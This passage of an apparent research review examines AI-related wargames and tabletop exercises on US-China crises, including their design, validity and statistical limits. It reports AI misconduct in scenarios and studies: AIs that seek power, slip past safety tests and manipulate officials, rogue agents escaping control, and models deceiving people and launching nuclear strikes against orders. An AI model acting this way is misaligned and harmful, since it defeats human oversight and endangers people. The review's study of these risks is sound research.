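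The lack of a live opponent probably has the opposite effect. Two Moonshots players could consider an understanding with Beijing without meeting a Chinese negotiator who lied to them, while Intelligence Rising players learned from experience that the other side might cheat. But a live opponent can also negotiate a deal, which a scripted China could not, and the humans' best result in these games came from a deal between players.

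### Is a preventive attack rational, or even possible?

Theorists disagree about this as much as players do. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the race begins as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. Suppose each country can either cooperate or sabotage, and the results have the following values.

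| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| United States sabotages | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 from sabotage and 0 from cooperation. Sabotage is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

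RAND's model then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is a little surprising, since repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheats. It may not help if a side expects AGI to end the contest, because the winner would not have to fear punishment in the next round.

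*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The result depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If a country that sabotaged its rival and raced ahead alone would probably build something it couldn't control, its victory might be worth 2 instead of 4. Mutual cooperation, worth 3, would then be better than winning, so each country would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same, but would still choose sabotage if it did not.

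This fits the split among players in Two Moonshots, where those who thought AGI was dangerous to everyone wanted an understanding with China and those who saw it mainly as a prize wanted to win it. It also explains why cheating was so destructive in Intelligence Rising, because when cooperation depends on trust, one discovered lie can make attacking the sensible choice even for a player who never wanted to.

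A preventive attack would also be much harder in reality than in a game. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each power would deter the other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

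The games remove many of these difficulties. China's player watched Alphabet do the research openly, then crippled the leading American project in one move. In Two Moonshots, intelligence reports gave the Chinese programme's cost and deadline. Real leaders would have to guess at most of this, and might hold back because they were unsure what to attack or when. Cyber sabotage is a partial exception, because a government could try it without destroying hundreds of buildings and might hope to avoid blame. The games may therefore be a better guide to how tempting sabotage would be than to how likely a missile strike is.

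### When an AI goes wrong during the race

These exercises mostly study how players respond to falling behind a rival, rather than to an AI accident. Two Moonshots has no accident. In the Singapore Agreement game, China attacked because Alphabet had broken a promise and seemed close to AGI, not because its AI had malfunctioned. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where AI agents escaped, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted China's help, but by then the agents had spread worldwide and were no use to either side.

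Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development in Intelligence Rising. A crisis could slow development down or speed it up. An accident that damaged both blocs would give them a reason to stop together, but if an accident shut down only the leading company, its rivals might see a chance to overtake it.

The facilitators also noticed that technology companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments and then neglect it internally, while governments reacted slowly. Such a government might not hear about a near miss until the same problem had caused a disaster. A company would have good reason to say nothing if it expected its competitors to keep going while it fixed the problem.

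In the AI Futures game with a worried China, a visible accident might have helped China argue for a pause, but none happened in time. The AIs wanted power but respected some ethical limits, and they had no reason to cause an accident. The American companies' safety tests did not reveal the problem because they looked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which these AIs would have avoided anyway. Meanwhile, the AIs exploited conflicts between the humans and became very persuasive advisers to the people in charge.

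## What is known of government exercises, Russia scenarios and Chinese players?

Most players so far have been Americans in games run by think tanks and universities. Governments have disclosed much less about their own exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a workshop on the future of AI with an independent think tank, which published a report on it. The American cybersecurity agency has described two exercises on AI-related cyber incidents. None of these events was meant to test how leaders would handle a nuclear-armed rival after an AI failure. Americans and Chinese have acted out an AI accident together at least once, according to an anonymous American who took part in the talks. Governments may also have played such crises in secret.

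### Canada's seven futures

About 30 people attended the workshop that CIGI held with the Privy Council Office in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker.

The organisers combined three uncertainties about AI in 2030: how far its abilities will have advanced (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and whether one, two or many developers will lead (three). This gave 30 possible futures. They picked a few that raised neglected security problems, and participants discussed seven versions.

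| AI in 2030 | Some of what participants feared | Some of what they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Little better than today's, but in use everywhere | Dependence on a few systems; more capable criminals | More information sharing between security services and companies |
| Just short of AGI | Loss of human expertise; AI agents colluding | Incident reporting modelled on aviation |
| Several companies control superintelligences | Corporate rivalry; monopoly; sudden nationalisation | Agreements on nationalisation made in advance |
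| Two rival states each control one | Pre-emptive action after misjudging who is ahead | Information-sharing protocols and verification |
| Only the United States controls one | A nuclear strike by a rival | Emergency plans; new international bodies |
| Only China controls one | World war; annexation of Taiwan; global surveillance | Diplomacy and pressure from allied countries |
| Nobody controls it | Human extinction or enslavement | International agreements to prevent it; shutdown switches; offline backups |

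The workshop was closer to a seminar than to a wargame. CIGI describes no roles, moves or opposing sides, so participants could say that a rival might strike first without having to decide whether to strike first themselves.

Their reasoning was uneven across the two futures in which only one country had superintelligence. If it was the United States, they thought a rival might start a nuclear war before the gap in power grew too wide. If it was China, they mostly proposed diplomacy, because confronting a country with superintelligence would probably fail. That risk of failure should discourage America's rivals too. Timing may explain the difference, since the rival in the American case strikes early, while in the Chinese case others may notice China's advantage too late. It may also be easier to imagine an enemy striking first than to imagine one's own allies doing so.

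Participants also thought perceptions could matter more than the technology. A country might provoke an attack merely by seeming close to superintelligence. In one version of the American future, the United States pretends to destroy its system under an agreement and carries on in secret. A rival that considered this possible would have trouble trusting any deal, much as players in the Singapore Agreement game did after catching each other cheating.

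The workshop also gives a rare view from a country that would not be one of the main rivals. Participants feared American superintelligence less than Chinese superintelligence because they regarded the United States as an ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested hoping to stay on good terms with Washington. No player in the American games represented a government whose main option was to hope for good relations with a stronger power.

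Participants' support for international agreements is less informative because they had read a background paper beforehand. CIGI adapted the scenarios in its report from that paper. In the scenario about an uncontrolled superintelligence, people would most likely be unable to stop it once it could outthink them. Anyone who accepts that premise will favour prevention. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise faced less powerful rogue agents and spent more of their effort on containment.

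### Practising for a cyber incident

The American exercises dealt with a more immediate problem. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend the country's networks and critical infrastructure. It held its first AI tabletop on 13 June 2024, according to *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. More than 50 AI experts worked through a simulated cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system and practised sharing information about it.

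CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the aims of this exercise and a second one. The agency wanted to learn what information would be useful for companies and governments to share during an AI incident, how companies would respond to a multi-stage incident, and where their response plans were weak. Companies, federal agencies and international partners took part.

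The main product was an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". CISA planned to include lessons from the exercises, and tested a draft in the second one with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI. This is a more practical result than most think-tank games produce. Players in Robot Insurgency asked for plans that should already have been written. CISA was writing such a plan and could find its faults before an emergency.

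But those players needed more than a plan for sharing information. Such a plan might help an American company warn the government that its agents had escaped, though it would not help the president decide whether to contact Beijing or move ships towards Taiwan. CISA's summary also lists what the agency hoped to learn rather than what participants did, so it does not show whether they shared information quickly, withheld it or disagreed about who was in charge.

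### AI as a tool for running exercises

Armed forces also use AI to plan and write exercises, which is different from practising what to do when AI fails. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes two recent cases. The US Army's III Armored Corps tested AI planning tools with British and Polish partners, and NATO staff used an AI-enabled system to write exercise material. Such an exercise may show that a tool saves time, but unless the tool goes wrong during the exercise, it provides little evidence of how a commander would respond to the tool's bad advice.

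NATO has a large exercise programme in which it could test its response to an AI failure during a crisis. About 8,000 people from all 32 member states took part in STEADFAST DUEL 2026, a simulated defence of the alliance. The commentary in Eurasia Review mentions no AI failure in that scenario. It is unclear whether NATO, the EU, the British government or a European research institute has run a crisis exercise about one. The European sessions that the UK AI Security Institute helped develop involved harm from AI, but criminals were responsible and no nuclear-armed rival was involved.

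An exercise can also cause an incident. On 9 November 1979, the headquarters of North American Aerospace Defense Command mistakenly sent out a recorded scenario of a missile attack. American air-defence aircraft took off in response, none of them carrying nuclear weapons. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes.

The commentary gives a hypothetical example of how AI could make this mistake harder to catch. One AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. If the "exercise" label is lost, an officer sees three reports that seem to confirm one another, although all of them come from the same invented strike. Requiring the officer's approval would not help much, because the officer would believe the strike was real.

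The proposed remedy would turn an exercise that uses AI into a test of AI failure. The exercise's directors would remove the label from a fictional report, or send a simulated order towards a real military system, and see how far it got before a person or system stopped it. This would show whether a safeguard works, unlike the Hoover game, in which the weapon misfires whatever players choose.

### Russian forces without a Russian crisis

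Exercises can also frighten a rival. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces made unusual preparations for war. American intelligence reviewers later concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, though the reviewers were unsure how far the fear had spread. A game about AI and Russia would need to examine this kind of misunderstanding.

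In RAND's *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to pit an American army company, a unit of typically one or two hundred soldiers, against a Russian one. New rules covered fully autonomous combat vehicles, remotely driven vehicles, and AI that helped crews understand what was happening around them. The rules also gave these systems weaknesses, such as vulnerability to jamming.

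Participants played one game without the new systems and one with them. Opponents easily exploited the clear disadvantages that remotely operated vehicles had against both autonomous and crewed ones. Players sent robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts and often used them explicitly as bait. The Russian side could stay where it was, partly because there was little reconnaissance or long-range fire to force it to move.

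All of this concerns how well the forces fight once a battle has begun. No player had to decide whether to start the war, accept an explanation for an accident, threaten nuclear use or offer a ceasefire, so a Russian company holding its position on the game board is not evidence that Moscow would show restraint. Tarraf and colleagues instead wanted to show that soldiers and engineers could use such games to work out what an AI-enabled vehicle should be able to do.

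The results suggest two ways battlefield incentives could complicate a crisis. When the enemy jams a vehicle's radio link, a person can no longer approve each shot. If remotely controlled vehicles keep losing, commanders will have a reason to want more autonomy, whatever their political leaders prefer. Using robots as bait also makes sense in a battle because losing one kills nobody, but on a tense border before any fighting, the bait could become the first target of a war.

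Results from Taiwan scenarios are also a poor substitute for games about Russia. In the Hoover game, America's allies wait silently to see what Washington does. NATO makes decisions by consensus, so if an AI weapon killed Russian soldiers, its members would have to agree on a joint explanation and response while Moscow decided whether to believe them. A game with one American team cannot show how long that would take, or what would happen if the governments disagreed about whose system had failed.

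### Who plays China?

In American exercises, China's moves usually come from a script or from American players. Even in the Hoover game, Washington staffers and China specialists played the Chinese commanders.

In CSIS's Red Kraken exercise, members of two US House committees played Washington, and a custom AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on the transport networks the United States would need for deploying troops.

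An agent of this kind has some advantages over an American pretending to be Chinese. It can draw on far more examples than most players could remember, and its designers can run it again against another team. But the documented operations include only those that someone discovered, and doctrine describes how an organisation intends to act, while its leaders may act differently when they are frightened. The game also used AI to represent a deliberate attacker, so it did not test how Beijing would respond if an American AI killed Chinese citizens by mistake.

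### Americans and Chinese at the same table

That question did come up in a series of unofficial, or "Track 2", talks between American and Chinese experts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) draws on interviews with two American participants. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other, a former senior official who asked to remain anonymous, described the role-play.

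The participants gave the countries invented names, such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, one country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. Part of the exercise was to prove that an algorithm had made a mistake and that nobody had intended the death. The participants soon saw that neither government would believe the other's explanation in a relationship as tense as that between the United States and China. A country could not prove that the killing was an accident unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety and transparency.

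This addresses whether the victims' government should believe the explanation, the decision that the Hoover game left out. With people from both countries present, the explanation itself became the problem. The result suggests that the Hoover game's "status quo" version may have been optimistic in scripting China to call for calm soon after the shooting.

The former official called the exercise an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss general principles. The group later worked on standards for testing military AI, including what should happen after an accident. The former official did not expect China or the United States to let the other's investigators examine its weapons. Each side would therefore need reason to trust that the other would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

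A discussion of acceptable error rates went less well. A Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected to a 25 per cent risk of an accident, he asked whether the loss was "one dead American". The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking. A 75 per cent level is within the range that the Hoover designers gave their less accurate weapon.

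DefenseScoop does not say which organisation convened the talks, when the role-play took place, who played which country, what each side did after the pilot's death, or whether anyone proposed retaliation. The source was explaining why the talks were worth holding, so had a reason to emphasise a moment when they changed Chinese minds, and a Chinese participant might remember the session differently.

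China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) also mentions that American and Chinese experts had simulated possible AI-related conflicts, and calls these simulations especially valuable. It gives no details, so it may be referring to the same talks.

### Seven years of talks at Brookings and Tsinghua

A better-documented dialogue links the Brookings Institution in Washington with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. According to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, it began in October 2019. Public accounts describe discussions, written proposals and a shared glossary, but no scenario that the two delegations played together.

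Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that the delegations agreed on several principles, including that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. By their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they were discussing the first six terms for the glossary, among them "autonomy and automation". They compared their governments' published definitions instead of trying to write shared ones. A joint exercise would depend on this work, because without it two teams could both promise to keep a weapon under human control, mean different things, and accuse each other of lying after the weapon fired.

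Members of the dialogue have since made more specific proposals. BOL News reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. Officials could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The experts fear something like a flash war, in which one country mistakes the other's automated defence for an attack and retaliates before officials can find out what happened. The delegations could play this scenario with and without the hotline to test whether a message from a rival changes anyone's mind, which the role-play with the dead pilot gives reason to doubt.

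Such an exercise might never become public. R. David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial talks let experts explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams chose to work discreetly, and the Americans who spoke to DefenseScoop asked it not to publish until their meeting in Thailand was over. A Chinese expert playing a general may speak more freely if nobody will report a decision to retaliate. Privacy makes joint exercises easier to arrange but keeps outsiders from learning what the players chose.

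## How much do the design and the small number of games shape the results?

Most of the exercises described so far have little internal validity, meaning that they provide little evidence that one thing in the game caused another. A script, a form or a facilitator's question could have produced the reported results. These exercises also had too few runs to show how often players would act in a given way, or to rule out large effects. These weaknesses matter less for the many games designed mainly to discover problems.

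### Scripts, forms and orders

In the Hoover game, the weapon fires on the Chinese militia whatever a team advises, and Lamparth and colleagues gave every team the same options for its second move. A team that had advised against using the weapon was therefore responding to an accident it had tried to prevent, and might have been more willing to apologise. A team that had wanted automatic fire was responding partly to its own mistake, and might have been more willing to defend the decision. The published results combine the two groups.

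Scripts keep the teams' answers comparable, but they can also determine those answers. RAND's researchers chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency, so the second turn always revealed rogue agents spreading around the world. By then, almost any recommendation a group could make had to involve other countries.

Response forms can also shape the results. In the Hoover game's first move, four of the seven options counted as aggressive, compared with 12 of 14 in the second. A team that ticked one box at random in each move would have had a 57 per cent chance of seeming aggressive before the accident and an 86 per cent chance afterwards. "Military action" and its three sub-options also counted separately in the second move, so a team that recommended only deterrence may have counted as aggressive twice.

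League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks, add that games give players a strong bias towards action. People who have come to manage a crisis are unlikely to recommend waiting, especially when they have to select their "response actions" on a form.

The players' orders matter too. In Hoover's game, the fictional president ranked protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last. Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of these priorities on language models by removing them from the briefing. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at nearby Chinese vessels about 17 percentage points more often, and to let the AI weapon fire automatically about 14 points more often. GPT-4 was less likely to hold fire. The priorities made no detectable difference in the second move. Every human team received them, so nobody knows whether people would have been more cautious without them.

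### Facilitators, referees and note-takers

RAND's facilitator, who plays the National Security Advisor, can steer a group through the exercise's questions. Smith and colleagues report that attribution "emerged" as a key need in Robot Insurgency, but players were invited to consider who was responsible, so the subject would probably have come up in all four groups even if nobody had thought it the most important problem.

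RAND also set out to learn which capabilities and playbooks were missing, so it's no surprise that players wanted both. Their specific requests, such as a back channel to Beijing, are more informative.

In refereed games, the referee decides whether each action works. Stephen Downes-Martin, who has studied how wargames fail, argues that referees are therefore the dominant players, although organisers assume they are impartial. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much referees' rulings can vary by having AI referees judge all 378 actions from nine scripted games again, using the original dice rolls. The games came from an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

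In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the action needed a 9 and the roll gained 2, so it succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target, it required a 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Running the same AI referee again changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when the referee had to start from the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent when it chose the number itself. At the higher rate, about six of the 42 actions in each game would have turned out differently with the same referee and the same dice.

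A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes only rose from 271 to 279, so checking the overall success rate would not reveal how many outcomes had changed. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often that finding appeared.

Epstein's paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and he belongs to the organisation that ran the exercise. Human referees may be more or less consistent than AI ones, but a single ruling can matter. In the Singapore Agreement game, the American president fired nuclear weapons after a dice roll ruled out an American offer to submit to Chinese leadership. A slightly easier target for that roll could have ended the game peacefully.

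Someone has to interpret the two hours of conversation in a RAND tabletop, even though no one has to rule on success. According to Smith and colleagues, notetakers recorded both what players asked for and what their discussion implied would be useful. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then picked out the key issues. Readers can't always tell a player's request from an analyst's inference. Two analysts could instead work through the notes separately and publish how often they agreed.

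### What 48 teams can detect

The Hoover game is the largest experiment on an AI accident, and its most surprising result is that the weapon's accuracy had no detectable effect. If the researchers split the 48 teams evenly, 24 read about the more accurate weapon and 24 about the less accurate one. Suppose that about half of all teams would choose a given option, such as automatic fire. The smallest difference between the groups that the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

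2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.40, or 40 percentage points.

The square root, about 14 points, is the typical chance error in the difference between two groups of 24. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives the 80 per cent chance of detection.

A study of this size could therefore reliably detect an effect only if accuracy changed the share of teams choosing the option from about 30 to 70 per cent. A change from 40 to 60 per cent would still matter a great deal to a navy, but the study would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. Detecting it reliably would take about 98 teams on each side of the comparison, or almost 900 players at Hoover's average team size. A finding of "no effect" in the Hoover results does not, then, rule out a large effect.

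Positive results from small studies also need care because they can overstate the size of an effect. With 24 teams in each group, a difference has to reach about 28 percentage points to count as significant. If China's posture changed some choice by 20 points, the result would have been significant only if the estimate was too large.

The CSIS exercises on a rival's AI had even less chance of finding an effect. With 29 players split into two groups, they could reliably detect a difference in a yes-or-no choice only if it was at least about 52 percentage points.

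### Four runs out of four

Smith and colleagues often report that something happened in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, such as a call for cooperation with China. If a proportion *p* of all similar groups would behave this way, the chance of seeing it in all four runs is *p*⁴, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.47. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the true rate is therefore about 47 per cent, so the result is compatible with fewer than half of similar groups calling for cooperation. Ten out of ten would raise the lower bound to only 74 per cent, and it would take 29 runs without an exception to reach 90 per cent.

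Even this assumes that the four groups were a random sample. They were not, and no formula can fully correct for how RAND selected participants and ran the games. It chose people partly for their connection to AI policy, some on the recommendation of its own experts or earlier invitees, and it adjusted the scenario between runs.

Some claims about all four runs are also weaker than they sound. In every run, "at least some" players argued that the country would need AI for cyber defence. With 11 to 14 players in each run, a view held by only one person in five would have about a 75% chance of coming up in all four.

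The analysts also chose which patterns to report after reading the notes. If 30 topics each had an even chance of coming up in any run, about two of them would come up in all four runs by chance. A stronger test would be to name the expected pattern in advance and look for it in new groups.

### The games nobody has read about

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* mentions "hundreds" of simulations. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Two Moonshots cover 20 of them. Shamir and colleagues describe three European sessions, and RAND's studies of loss of control and societal warfare add at most 33 more. Some runs may appear in two reports, so the total covered is at most 56. If "hundreds" means at least 200, these reports cover no more than 28 per cent of the simulations.

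The gap may have innocent explanations. Some sessions were probably meant to train the participants, and officials may speak more freely if nobody will publish an account. Reports also take time to write. In October 2025, Girven promised further after-action reports, and RAND has since published several.

Nobody outside RAND can tell whether the published runs are typical. The public record would make players look calmer than they were if groups that wanted to attack China were too sensitive to write about, or more reckless if dramatic sessions were more likely to be published because they made better reports. RAND could settle much of this by publishing a list of all runs with the date, the scenario, the mix of players and each group's final recommendation.

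### Can language models supply more games?

Recruiting another 150 teams of experts would be expensive, but language models can play hundreds of games in hours. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether models could replace human players by using three models to simulate teams in the Hoover game. The GPT-3.5 teams matched the human teams in how often they chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, while the GPT-4 teams matched on ten and the GPT-4o teams on nine.

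A match means only that the researchers found no significant difference. With 80 simulated games per configuration and 48 human teams, they would often have missed differences smaller than about 25 points. The newer models matched the human teams less closely than the oldest did, so there was no sign that progress in AI was producing better substitutes for human players.

The simulated teams were poor imitations in other ways. Each player typically spoke once, and they rarely disagreed. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the teams' choices. Letting the players talk for longer made the teams more aggressive and increased the number of actions they chose, so a researcher could change the results with a setting unrelated to the crisis.

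All three models are old, but research on newer ones does not suggest that they are reliable substitutes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including OpenAI's o1. The models deceived people and took catastrophic actions without being told to, even launching nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Models also differ widely. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an earlier comparison in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when playing the United States. The choice of model is therefore part of the design, and it can affect the result as much as a script can.

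Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave his three models a longer and freer game than Hoover's, lasting up to 40 turns. The widely reported figure of nuclear use in 20 of his 21 games presumably counts a game if either side fired. Individually, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Payne also reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, which are much less serious than firing, in 95 per cent of games.

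The rules caused some of the escalation. Payne included random accidents, in which the program replaced a side's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that side what had happened. Because accidents never made a choice milder, on average they pushed the games towards war. At least one occurred in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had made an already extreme choice worse, while Gemini chose it once.

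Deadlines may have had an even larger effect. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight that had a deadline. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of.

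A lack of gentler options can't explain why the models never conceded. Eight of the 30 options on the menu were concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one.

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) warned against applying Payne's results to the real world because his scenarios were extreme and often threatened a side with a first strike or annihilation. It also pointed out that he did not use the companies' best models.

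League and Dawson ran their own game in response to findings like Payne's. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis and let the AI players set their own agendas. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only after Red received an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

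This suggests that the goals in a game may matter more than any warlike tendency in the models. Other researchers blame the training data, which they think contains far more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot choose between these explanations. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's picked from a list, so the list could still explain some of the difference.

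This question should be fairly easy to answer. Researchers could give several models the same border crisis in four versions (with an assigned objective, a menu, both, or neither) and play each version a hundred times. This would show whether either feature makes these models escalate, but it would not explain why people do.

League and Dawson warn that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running a thousand games measures that model's behavior precisely but doesn't show how far it is from human behavior. They recommend comparing models from different companies and checking the results against evidence from outside the models. For a US–China crisis, much of that evidence would have to come from games with human experts, which are scarce.

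### Games meant to find problems

Many designers would reply that these statistical objections miss the purpose of their exercises. League and Dawson distinguish analytic games, which are built like experiments and repeated to test a hypothesis, from games for teaching or exploration. Smith and colleagues explain that games help researchers explore a problem when they do not yet know which factors matter or how they are related. Girven compares RAND's games to the feedback that keeps a machine under control, because officials can learn from a simulated crisis before a real one.

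A single run can be enough to identify a problem. One Robot Insurgency group pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications that governments would use to organise a response. Officials should take that problem seriously even though only one group in four raised it. Downes-Martin thinks the reasoning behind players' decisions is more valuable than the decisions themselves, and that organisers are wrong to treat the decisions as a game's main product. An engineer can check the argument about telecommunications, and its correctness doesn't depend on how many people make it.

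Repeating an exercise still helps to uncover more problems. If one group in five would think of a particular problem, there is a 59 per cent chance that it will come up in four runs and an 89 per cent chance that it will come up in ten. Varied groups should uncover more than similar ones, which is why RAND sought players from many backgrounds.

This argument supports RAND's lists of missing plans and capabilities, but gives little support for treating "in all exercises" as a forecast of what officials would do. Smith and colleagues mostly avoid that mistake and leave judgements about the best policies until they have enough runs. A fixed story also limits what a game can explore. For example, a group that wants to telephone Beijing in the first turn can't find out what might go wrong with the call.

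RAND could test some of its findings with experiments. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs might let players trace a cyberattack quickly, an ability the original groups wanted. If RAND gave it to a random half of the groups and changed nothing else, it could test whether faster attribution makes groups less likely to confront China over an attack China didn't carry out. Detecting a difference of 40 percentage points would take about 48 runs, slightly fewer than the 52 that RAND held across nine scenarios in about a year.

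## Do players behave as leaders do in a real crisis?

Players sometimes behave as real leaders do, but nobody knows how often, because no great-power crisis has yet begun with an AI failure. Officials in Cold War games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, as real leaders have been, and officials who gamed the Vietnam War chose the same failing strategy as their government. But a 1983 game ended with half a billion dead, while the real superpowers avoided war that year. After four real accidents and false alarms involving nuclear-armed rivals, governments accused each other, stalled and sometimes lied, but none retaliated with force. Four cases are few, and most were much milder than the crises in the exercises.

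### What players don't have to face

External validity is how well a result from a game carries over to real crises. A game leaves out several factors that would influence a real leader, and each could shift behaviour in either direction.

| What the game lacks | Why real leaders might be more forceful than players | Why they might be more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Real deaths | Grief and anger create pressure for revenge | A wrong decision would kill real people |
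| Political cost | Voters and opponents may punish a leader who looks weak | A failed war could end a career |
| Days or weeks of crisis | Exhaustion and repeated provocation wear down patience | Leaders can wait, check facts and talk privately |
| The actual leader | The person in office may tolerate more risk than the players | Giving an order is a heavier responsibility than recommending one |

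Fictional deaths affect players. In Lin-Greenberg's shootdown games, the teams that lost a crew retaliated and the teams that lost a drone did not. But a real president would also see the funerals on television and have to explain to the families any decision not to retaliate.

The last row matters for most of the AI exercises, because their players advise a fictional president who then decides. An adviser can recommend a strike while expecting the president to choose something milder. If several advisers reason this way, the group's recommendation will be tougher than anything its members would order themselves.

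Unlike real leaders, players also have an audience in the other people in the room. A former official who hopes to return to government may want to impress colleagues by looking tough or sensible, depending on the colleagues.

These pressures work in both directions, so analysts can't correct a game's results by assuming that real leaders would be somewhat more careful. They need evidence about how past players' behavior compared with that of real leaders.

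### The case for trusting games

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that the main strength of wargames as a research method is ecological validity, meaning that behaviour in the test resembles behaviour in the real world. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, sets out their four reasons: games immerse people more than surveys do, expert players resemble decision-makers more than ordinary survey respondents do, players argue with one another as officials would, and players have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

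The fourth reason hardly applies to the Hoover game or RAND's tabletops, whose scripts do not change with players' decisions. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues include "consequence-based outcomes" in their definition of a wargame, so a fully scripted tabletop might not count as one. Their argument better supports games with a live opponent, such as Intelligence Rising.

In *Play to prevent*, an article about using wargames to study AI and nuclear risk, Rautenbach also credits games with greater external validity than surveys or interviews. That may well be true, but Tecott points out that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough. She thinks it is a leap to assume that players would think as policymakers would when the real stakes are destroyed cities and millions of deaths. She adds that a finding from one fictional "road to war" may not hold for another, and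 that designers struggle to represent how an adversary thinks.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say that games are better at explaining behaviour than at predicting it. Tecott finds this too modest, since anyone who learns what causes a behaviour should also get better at predicting it. The Hoover result about China's posture, for example, gives some reason to expect that a rival's behaviour after an accident will influence real advisers too. But the share of teams that chose a given response is a poor estimate of the chance that a real government would choose it.

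### Officials, students and mathematicians

The best evidence on how officials play comes from the Cold War. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) studied American games in which senior officials faced a possible nuclear war. Players held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

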